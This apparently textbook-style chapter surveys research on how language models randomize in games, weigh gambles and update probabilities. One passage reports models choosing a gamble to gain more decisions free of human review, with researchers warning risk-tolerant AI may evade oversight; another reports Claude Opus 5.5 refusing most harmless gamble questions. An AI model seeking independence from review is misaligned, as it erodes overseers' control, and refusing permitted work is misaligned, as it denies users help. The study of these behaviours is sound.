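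A model's tendency to repeat the same answer is often harmless when someone wants only one good answer. It matters when many answers together must follow certain proportions, or when an opponent can gain an advantage by predicting the next move, as in the games in the next section.

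## Playing a game in which the best strategy is to be random

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always chooses heads, or who strictly alternates, loses every round once the opponent notices the pattern. A player who flips a fair coin gives the opponent no pattern to use. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) mentions that shops hold sales at random times so that rivals cannot anticipate their prices, and that tax authorities audit at random to deter evasion.

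Game theorists call a choice made with set probabilities a mixed strategy. Playing one well requires choosing the right probabilities and then acting on them. Foster tested these two skills separately in November 2026.

### Why a bigger prize should not change the choice

Foster used a version of the game with unequal prizes. The Row player earns more when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the Column player earns more when they don't.

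| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row ku, Column u | Row u, Column 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | Row u, Column 2u | Row 2u, Column u |

The base prize u was $10, $100 or $1,000, and the multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8. Raising k raises only Row's prize for Top and Left.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can earn more on average by changing only their own strategy. A player has no reason to mix two actions unless both earn the same on average, so each player's probabilities must make the opponent indifferent. If Row plays Top with probability x, Column earns (2 − x)u on average from Left and (1 + x)u from Right. These are equal when x = 1/2, whatever the value of k.

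Suppose Column plays Left with probability y. Row earns yku + (1 − y)u from Top and yu + (1 − y)2u from Bottom. These are equal when y = 1/k. As k rises from 2 to 8, Row should keep playing Top half the time, and Column should cut Left from 50% to 12.5%. The larger prize makes Top more attractive to Row, and Column offsets this by playing Left less often.

With u = $10 and k = 8, Row earns $18.75 on average in equilibrium and Column earns $15. If Row always plays Top, hoping to win $80, a Column player who expects this always plays Right. Column then earns $20 and Row only $10.

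### What the models chose

Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models played both roles, and every decision began a new conversation. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant" and did not mention randomness. It listed both players' earnings, but no one was paid.

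Foster labeled the actions with neutral letters such as J and F. Each prompt had 12 versions, which covered three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both orders of listing the actions. The open-weight models answered each version 40 times and the commercial models 10 times. The table shows their choices at k = 8 with reasoning on.

| Model | Top, as Row | Left, as Column |
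|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 46.9% |

People also respond to the size of their own prize. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports an experiment in which 96% of the subjects playing Row chose Top when the prize was this large.

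Top earns more than Bottom whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight, as four of the six models did. Against Haiku's choices as Column, with u = $10, Top earns about $21.70 on average and Bottom about $18.30. But Top is a mistake against an opponent who expects it. As Column, Gemini expected Row to go for the large prize and never played Left. Yet as Row, it usually assumed that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. If Gemini played itself, its Row player would usually earn $10 when Bottom would have earned $20.

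### How an average near one half can hide fixed choices

When k = 2, both players should choose each action half the time. With reasoning on, Gemma chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Top came first in half of the prompt versions, so Gemma chose Top as Row in exactly 50% of its replies. This matches the average for the best strategy, but an opponent who knew the wording of the prompt could have predicted every choice.

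Nemotron's 46.9% in the table has the same cause. When playing as Column, it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies. Researchers can detect mixing only by looking at repeated answers to the same version of a prompt. Averages can mislead in studies of people too. Foster notes that groups in laboratory games often come close to the equilibrium frequencies while the individuals in them do not.

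### Solving the game on paper

Working out the equilibrium is a task with one right answer, and the models mostly got it right. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. All 16 from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen3.8 contained the correct equilibrium, and 17 of Haiku's 20 replies as Column gave the correct probabilities for its own role. In every one of these replies, the model then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

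When playing as Column, the model sometimes chose Right because it has the higher probability in equilibrium. In other replies, it reasoned that both actions would earn it the same amount and chose Left because that could bring the two players more money in total. Both actions do earn the same against an opponent who randomizes correctly, so choosing without randomizing seems harmless within any one reply. But the model earns less when many copies of it follow the same argument to the same action and an opponent learns which one it is.

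Earlier models had the same problem. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024), Mistral v0.3 correctly gave the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies as 50% heads and 50% tails. But in 1,000 games, it chose heads 78% of the time, or 82% when the prompt told it to play the equilibrium. In late 2025, Yang and Zhang found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could work out the right mixture for a version with unequal prizes, but almost always played the more likely action. When Yang and Zhang recast the game as a contest between a startup and a dominant rival, models were much less likely to look for the equilibrium and tried to outguess the rival instead.

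A correct answer about a famous game may come from memory. When Silva let Mistral write code to choose its move in ordinary matching pennies, Mistral wrote a fair coin flip, which is correct. It wrote the same coin flip for a modified game in which it should have played heads only one time in five.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested language models on random payoff tables with no names or stories attached. They gave the small model Qwen3.5-9B four attempts at each game. At least one attempt came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player and in 2% of games with five. Choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff did better, at 72% and 28%. Training on solved games with two or three actions raised the model's results to 100% and 61%. A program can compute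 a solution to each of these games, so developers can train the skill using known solutions.

### Acting on probabilities that the prompt supplies

Foster's other experiment had no opponent, and the models didn't have to work out a strategy. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter otherwise. As in the coin flips in the previous section, the models mostly chose the more likely option.

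Reasoning made Qwen3.8 worse at randomizing. When it answered immediately, it chose the less likely letter in 14.7% of its replies to prompts with unequal odds, close to the correct 17.3%. With reasoning, it never did so in 3,840 replies, and its average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Nemotron also became more deterministic with reasoning, but its error fell from 29.8 to 18.7 points. Without reasoning, it had favoured whichever letter the prompt gave a probability for, even when that probability was 1%. The three commercial models, which Foster tested only with reasoning, chose the less likely letter 6 times in 2,880 replies, compared with about 500 if they had followed the odds exactly.

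Foster varied the temperature for the open-weight models when they answered immediately. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen3.8's error from 17.6 to 9.1 points, and raising it to 1.25 didn't help further. Gemma never chose the less likely letter at any temperature that still gave reliably usable replies. A higher temperature can't produce the right mixture in the game, because it pushes choices towards an even split whatever the equilibrium is. When Gemma played Column at k = 8, its share of Left rose from 28% to 32%, further from the correct 12.5%.

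When the models could see their own past choices, they followed patterns instead of giving fixed answers. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row while seeing its earlier ones. At 50–50 odds, five of the six models chose each letter about equally often, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who always expected a switch would usually be right. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do this in about 12.

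Language models can also fail to randomize in actual play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models from 2024 play 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves, with the 50–50 equilibrium stated in the prompt. Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen2.5 models came close to equal frequencies by alternating between heads and tails. If both players alternate in step, their choices always match or always differ, so the same player wins every round. This happened in some games under greedy decoding, and the loser never adapted.

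### What a random number tool repaired

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models chose whether to request a number and how to use it.

When the prompt supplied the probabilities, all six models used the tool in at least 99% of their decisions. Doing so reduced their average errors to between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce.

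Results in the game were mixed. The next table shows play at k = 8 with the tool available. The last two columns cover all the games and both roles. They show how much more an opponent who has studied the model's choices could earn, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium earnings.

| Model | Used tool as Row | Top, as Row | Left, as Column | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
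|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | – | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 55% | 11% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 58% | 16% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78% | 0% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 99% | 9% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 74% | 9% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 53% | 31% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Gemma used the random-number tool in 98% of its decisions when k was 2, but in only 7% when k was 4 or 8. It drew a number when neither action looked better and ignored the tool when the large prize made Top attractive. Nemotron nearly always drew a number, but as Column it still played Left far too often, so it was choosing the wrong mixture. Foster cautions that the text describing the tool may also have influenced the models, so the random numbers may not account for all of the improvement.

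An earlier experiment also found that access to randomness is not enough to make models play randomly. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) had five models play a game in which each side races seven horses of different speeds, one per round. Choosing at random is an equilibrium of this game. Each round, a program suggested a horse at random. The stronger models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, followed these suggestions mainly when the prompt told them that random play was the equilibrium. The weaker models largely ignored the suggestions even when told this.

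### How much predictability costs

To estimate the opponent's gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to find the opponent's best action and the other to measure what that action would earn. For the commercial models, each half contained only five replies per prompt.

Nemotron lost the most because it tended to choose the first-listed action. When Left came first, an opponent could play Top and collect the large prize nearly every time. With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but the samples were small, and Luna's true figure could plausibly be as high as 9%.

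These losses could spread when many people delegate decisions to the same model. Two copies of Gemma playing as Row at k = 8 with the same prompt agreed 99% of the time, while two players who mixed correctly would agree half the time. An opponent could therefore learn from one user's agent how to beat another's. When the right mixture is known, Foster suggests stating the probabilities in the prompt and supplying a random number tool.

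In games that involve more than guessing the opponent's move, a model can mix poorly and still lose very little. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had models play newly generated card games with betting, and computed the equilibrium for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against a program that played the equilibrium, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Breaking even does not show that a model mixes well, because the program doesn't exploit patterns in its opponent's play.

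The researchers therefore chose situations in which the equilibrium requires a random choice and gave each model the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest player, varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. Even so, an opponent who knew its habits in these situations could have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal, assuming Astra played the equilibrium everywhere else. Hidden cards probably limit this gain, since an opponent who knows what a model does with each hand still has to guess which hand it holds.

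## Choosing between a sure sum and a gamble

Unlike matching pennies, where the right choice depends on an opponent, a lottery has no opponent, and a prompt can state its odds exactly. Suppose a model can have 8 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a decision-maker may reasonably give up some expected value for certainty, so choosing the 8 is not an error in the way a wrong answer in arithmetic is. Researchers therefore measure how much expected value a model gives up, and whether there is a good reason when that amount changes.

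### Finding the switching point

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used this gamble to find models' certainty equivalents. Models chose between the 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure sum. The researchers tested every whole number of tokens from 5 to 15 as the sure sum and repeated each choice 50 times. They then fitted a smooth curve to the share of runs in which the model took the sure sum. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve reaches 50%. If a model takes the sure sum in 20% of runs at 7 tokens and in 80% at 8, its certainty equivalent is about 7.5.

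A risk-neutral model values the gamble at 10 tokens, but it will often score 9.5 because the sure sums on this ladder are whole numbers. It gambles when the sure sum is 9, takes the sure sum when it is 11, and values the two options equally at 10. If it always takes the sure 10, its curve crosses 50% halfway between 9 and 10, whereas a model that always gambles at 10 scores 10.5 and is just as neutral. A slightly cautious model that values the gamble at 9.2 tokens also scores 9.5, because it makes the same choices as a neutral model that takes the sure 10.

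### Newer models choose by expected value

The study covered fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, in three sizes. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 would therefore have traded a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens for fewer than 8 guaranteed tokens, while GPT-5.6 was nearly risk-neutral.

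The smaller models approached risk neutrality less directly. The smallest size's certainty equivalent fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, while the middle size's rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to 10.02 in GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues also checked whether four newer models changed their choices when only the prompt changed. They reworded the prompt in 37 ways without changing its content, for example as "5 in 10 times you receive 20 Tokens". Another 31 versions included one that added "It is a Tuesday" and one that said a poker group would see the answer. The table shows how much the results varied, measured in tokens. The first column is the standard deviation across repeated runs, and the others show the largest difference between certainty equivalents. For rewordings and added sentences, that difference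 covers only the 80% of results that varied least.

| Model | Repeated runs | Rewording | Added sentence | Order of options | Sure sums shown together or apart | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

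Opus 5 varied the most of the four models in the researchers' figures, although their text calls it the most stable. A change of 1.46 tokens is large for a gamble worth 10, and the gamble itself had not changed.

### Larger stakes and other people's losses

A change in the stakes may justify a different choice. The researchers offered six models gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal probability, so the smallest paid $5 or $15.

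Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality whatever the amount. The four frontier models became more cautious as the amounts grew. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure sum about 8% below the gamble's expected value. Over the same range, this discount rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 would have accepted about $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. A model that looks neutral with small sums may therefore be cautious with large ones.

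Another experiment reused the gamble over 20 tokens. Nine models chose for themselves, for a person or for another AI system. The table shows the certainty equivalents of seven of these models.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
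| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models in the table were most cautious when choosing for a person. The caution of the other two, and of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, did not differ meaningfully with whom they were choosing for. The prompt told models to estimate the preferences of whoever they were choosing for, so the extra caution may reflect an estimate of what people want. That estimate would be reasonable, since people tend to be risk-averse.

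When giving the tokens a use changed a model's choices, it usually made the model more cautious. For an AI, more tokens meant either more computer chips or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, and for a person each token meant $10. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain version, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure sum. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no reliable shift in any comparison. Nobody received any chips or money, and the researchers take no position on whether the models treated the rewards as real.

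### Gambles in realistic stories

The researchers also wrote thirteen stories with the same structure. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund that returns 7% a year for a decade and one that is equally likely to return 12% or 2%. They varied the sure return to find the switching point, as they had with the tokens.

Most models treated most stories as they treated bare numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only about the pension fund, while Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six stories. When the pension fund could get a sure 6% return, Opus 5 chose it, though it acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average. It argued that a pension fund owes fixed amounts, so a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them.

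In another story, an AI system chooses how many of its decisions it may make without human review. Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14 in 100 to an even chance of 80 or 10, because it did not see independence as something to maximise. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini chose the gamble because they calculated that it averaged 45, more than a guaranteed 34.

In some additional stories, a bridge would close or regulators would seize a bank if the outcome fell below a threshold. Models were risk-averse and very consistent in these stories. On a scale where 0 is the gamble's worst payoff and 1 its best, rewording moved their switching points by only 0.01 to 0.06. In stories where the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved them by 0.15 to 0.24, which equals 3 to 5 tokens in the gamble over 20 tokens. The researchers tentatively suggest that a stated threshold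 gives the model one clear rule, whereas with a low number it has to decide each time whether to be cautious.

Claude Opus 5.5 declined to choose so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused every request to choose tokens for itself and 69% of requests to choose for a person, whereas Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 requests. In the story about independent decisions, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. This difference suggests that a safety filter was reacting to the phrasing. Opus 5.5's attitude to risk remains unknown, because a refusal accepts neither the gamble nor the sure sum, though the researchers describe the refusals as more extreme risk aversion.

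### Does arithmetic explain the change?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are both more risk-neutral and more stable because they calculate the gamble's expected value. A 50% chance of winning 20 has an expected value of 10 however the prompt is worded, so a model that calculates this and acts on it will always choose the same way, as it would in a deterministic task.

Two comparisons among the OpenAI models support this idea. Older models came closer to neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning than when they gave only an answer. They also came closer when one prompt listed all the sure sums than when each sum had its own prompt. Both conditions should make it easier to calculate. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because the sums ran from 5 to 15, and a model that switched near the middle of the list, at 10, would look neutral without calculating anything.

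Older models could often calculate expected value even when they chose the option with the lower one. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other AI models classify 13,538 replies that chose the lower-value option. Every older model except GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and the stated value was rarely wrong. These models had worked out which option was better on average but gave more weight to the story. Newer models ignored the story more often. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

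The dollar gambles are further evidence that calculation alone does not make a model risk-neutral. The prompt stated the expected value and asked for reasoning, yet the frontier models still became more cautious as the stakes rose. The ability to calculate may explain part of the change in bare gambles answered without reasoning. In the stories, the main change was that newer models acted on the result of the calculation, as the researchers also conclude. That conclusion relies on the models' written explanations, which may not reveal what caused a choice.

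### How well prospect theory describes models

Gambles with even odds and no losses leave out much of what is distinctive about human choices. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people depart from expected utility. Under the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. People also tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

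In a common version, a gain of x has the value x^σ and a loss of x has the value −λ × x^σ. A probability p receives the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, compare models with human estimates from an earlier study in Vietnam, which found σ = 0.67, λ = 2.63 and γ = 0.685. With these values, a 5% chance counts as about 11% and a 95% chance as about 85%. A person with these estimates would refuse an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, although the gamble gains $5 on average. The two outcomes get the same weight because they are equally likely, but the win is worth 20^0.67 ≈ 7.4 and the loss −2.63 × 10^0.67 ≈ −12.3.

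Changing the reference point can reverse a choice even when the final amounts are the same. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic pair of questions. In the first, people receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a choice between a final total of $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second.

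Researchers asked models six questions about preferences and found that, up to the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback contributed to this trend. Mikaelson and colleagues found the opposite trend, but the studies tested different things. A model can be neutral about risk when offered an even chance of a gain and still choose differently when a prompt presents the same money as a loss.

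Wang, Lin and colleagues tested whether prospect theory fits language models at all by giving seven models 35 pairs of gambles, 256 times each. They turned off reasoning in the open-weight models and told the other two not to calculate expected values, because the original experiments sought quick, intuitive answers. The error in the table is the average gap between predicted and actual choice rates. The last column shows the improvement over random guessing, where 0 means no improvement.

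| | σ | λ | γ | Error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
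| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Five models met the researchers' standard for an acceptable fit, which was an error of at most 0.20 and an improvement of at least 0.10. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B failed on both measures. Even some models with an acceptable fit had preferences unlike people's. Qwen2.5-7B's λ implies that it gave losses very little weight. GPT-5-mini's γ implies that it treated a 5% chance as almost zero, whereas people overweight such chances.

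### When "likely" replaces a percentage

The same researchers then replaced the percentages with words. To find out what a model took "likely" to mean, they had it choose between a "likely" win and a win with a stated probability, which they varied. They took the word's numerical meaning to be the probability at which the model chose each option half the time. This is the same method used to find a certainty equivalent, but it gives a probability instead of a sum of money. The seven models ranked 14 expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely", in a broadly similar order but gave them different numerical values.

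The researchers next replaced the odds in each gamble with a pair of words whose meanings for that model were close to those odds. The two probabilities in a gamble must add up to 1, so the researchers rescaled each pair's values. For example, words that meant 30% and 90% would be rescaled to 25% and 75%.

If models responded only to the probability, their choices should have stayed about the same. The values of σ stayed fairly stable for most models, but λ and γ shifted considerably. Mistral-7B changed most erratically, while Qwen2.5-32B was steadier. Prospect theory fitted Qwen2.5-7B worse with words than with numbers, but fitted Qwen2.5-14B better. Some of the change may have occurred because the words only approximated the original odds. The experiment also had no human comparison, so people might be just as inconsistent. Still, someone who wants consistent advice about a gamble should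 give a model percentages where they are known.

### Bids for a game with infinite expected value

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first toss adds 1/2 × $2 = $1 to the expected value, the second adds 1/4 × $4 = $1, and every later toss adds another $1, so the expected value is infinite. Yet people typically offer only a small amount to play.

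A low offer can be rational. Suppose a person's utility grows with the logarithm of the prize. A prize of 2^n dollars then has n times the utility of a $2 prize. The average number of tosses is 2, so the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum this person would value equally, is 2² dollars, or $4.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly with reasoning off. Twenty-six of them named a finite amount at a temperature of 0.7, with a median of $10, which looks like human caution.

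The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the expected value $21. At the same temperature, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with this figure. The limit removes the largest prizes and adds nothing, so the shorter game cannot be worth more to anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. But half the models had bid $10 or less for the full game, so at least 12 must have offered more for the shorter one. The most likely explanation is that the models calculated the expected value when it was finite and otherwise gave a number that sounded reasonable.

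Another version gave each model $10,000 to bid on 100 games at a fixed price per game. About half the models bid $100, the most they could afford. To break even, they would need to win $10,000, which in practice requires at least one prize of $8,192 or more. The chance of that in 100 games is about 2.4%. The expected winnings still exceed the bid because enormous prizes with tiny probabilities make up for the near-certain loss.

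Telling models to imagine being human changed their bids less than one might expect. This prompt raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112 across four changes to the game, at a temperature of 0. Similarly, instruction tuning lowered just over half of the bids compared with those of base models, but raised the number of human-like patterns only from 2 to 5 out of 42.

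Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found a similar mismatch in shopping choices that involved no gambles. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, they had twelve models choose between cheaper and better versions of products. Like people, every model chose the better version more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase. According to the theory they tested, a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of model and prompt combinations showed both changes. Similar choices are therefore weak evidence that a model will respond as a person would when the situation changes.

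### Changing a model's attitude to risk

If a model's attitude to risk doesn't suit a task, the easiest remedy is to prompt it to take a different one. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use. In one item, the model chooses between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. With a neutral prompt, all six models scored as average risk-takers. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be bold raised its score from 23 to 45, and telling it to be cautious lowered the score to 16.

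Such instructions can make a model more or less cautious, but they do not set an exact level of caution. To test finer control, the researchers defined a target utility function and used it to label the better of two gambles. Training models on these labelled examples helped them match the target on new gambles, but showing them up to 40 examples in the prompt did not. One training method taught the models to reproduce the labelled answer. Another, direct preference optimisation, taught them to favour that answer over the alternative, and it usually worked better. With this method, 85% to 98% of choices on new gambles matched the target. Because the labels included some random variation, even the target function would have matched only 94% to nearly 100%.

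The effect of this training carried over only partly to other kinds of risk. On a questionnaire about everyday behaviour, models trained to seek risk differed clearly from those trained to avoid it on financial questions, but much less on questions about health, ethics, leisure and social life. Training a model to avoid risk in lotteries may therefore not make it equally careful with medical advice.

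Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, changed the risk preferences of Gemma-2-9B without training it. They had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. After each choice, they kept the gamble it had picked and replaced the other at random, so the gambles it preferred came up most often. They then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted these preferences. Adding this pattern while the model answered made it more likely to gamble, and subtracting the pattern made it less likely.

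The method worked on four standard choices, such as a sure $3,000 against an 80% chance of $4,000, including versions with losses. A simpler pattern, derived from words associated with risk and safety, had little effect on these choices. The best pattern also changed how risky the model rated everyday actions such as cheating in an exam. However, it affected choices most in the network's 39th layer and ratings most in the 8th, so there may be no single place in the model that controls its attitude to risk.

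### Which attitude is right?

Expected value is a good guide to small gambles that come up often. Suppose a model chooses 100 times between a sure 8 tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. Always taking the sure sum yields 800 tokens. Always gambling yields 1,000 on average and less than 800 in under 2% of cases. A model that always takes the sure sum therefore gives up a fifth of the expected winnings to avoid a small risk. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model with a small sum, then hands it the whole portfolio and loses millions in potential gains because the model becomes cautious with the larger sum.

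But some choices come only once, and repeating a gamble doesn't always help. A pension fund can't average its returns over many decades if one bad decade leaves it unable to pay pensions. In the St. Petersburg game, a player who pays $100 a round will almost certainly lose money even over 100 rounds.

Maximizing expected value also assumes that every extra dollar is equally useful. A person with $100,000 whose utility grows with the logarithm of total wealth should give up almost nothing to avoid an even chance of $5 or $15. To avoid an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, the same person should accept a sure sum up to about 13% below the average. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to this, giving up about 15% at that level, but they also gave up about 5% when the average was $10, which is harder to justify. Growing more cautious as the stakes rise can therefore be correct, although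 the right amount of caution depends on the person's wealth, which the prompt did not mention.

Mikaelson and colleagues argue that AI agents serve users best when they adopt the attitude to risk that best fulfils the users' goals. This suggests judging a model's choices by the user's own attitude to risk. A young worker and a retiree with the same savings might reasonably want different investments. But a model often has to guess what the user's attitude is. Kimi K3's caution when choosing for people would be wrong for a risk-neutral user, and GPT-5.6 Sol's risk neutrality would be wrong for a cautious one.

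A user's attitude to risk also doesn't settle the choice when other people bear the loss. In the pension story, Opus 5 objected that the teachers had not agreed to stake their retirement on a coin flip. Many people feel that one should be more careful with other people's money, but the sure option may not protect them. In another run, Opus 5 chose the gamble over a sure 5% because pension funds typically count on about 7% a year, so the sure return would guarantee a shortfall. The gamble would give a fund that needs 7% a 50% chance of reaching it.

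Adapting to the situation also has a drawback, because the more a model's caution depends on the stakes and the story, the less a test shows about how the model will behave in use. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and do not treat consistency across situations as good in itself. Developers can reduce the problem by testing a model at the stakes it will face in use.

Sometimes the disagreement is about the goal instead. When GPT-5.6 Sol gambled to get more decisions without human review, it was maximising something its users may not want more of. The researchers warn that AI systems that tolerate risk may evade oversight if the possible gain is big enough. An agent that does not value its own independence has no reason to take that gamble, even if it is risk-neutral about money.

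Users can reduce guesswork by stating what an outcome is worth. "The fund must return at least 4% a year" is more specific than "be careful", and it rules out a gamble that might return 2%. The threshold stories suggest that such a limit would also make the model's choices more consistent.

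## Revising a probability when evidence arrives

In the previous section's gambles, the prompt fixed the odds. Often the odds change as information comes in, such as when a doctor receives a test result or a travel assistant sees which flight a customer chose. A language model then has to revise its probability by the right amount.

### Bayes' rule

The calculation starts from the prior, P(H), which is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E arrives. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

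P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E),

where P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses.

Psychologists have tested people on this rule since the 1960s with bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue ones, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws a red chip. The probability that it came from the mostly red bag is

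0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70.

If the person puts the chip back and draws red again, 0.70 becomes the new prior, and the posterior is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. Nobody knows which bag it is, but 0.84 is the only correct probability given the stated numbers, so computing it is a deterministic task.

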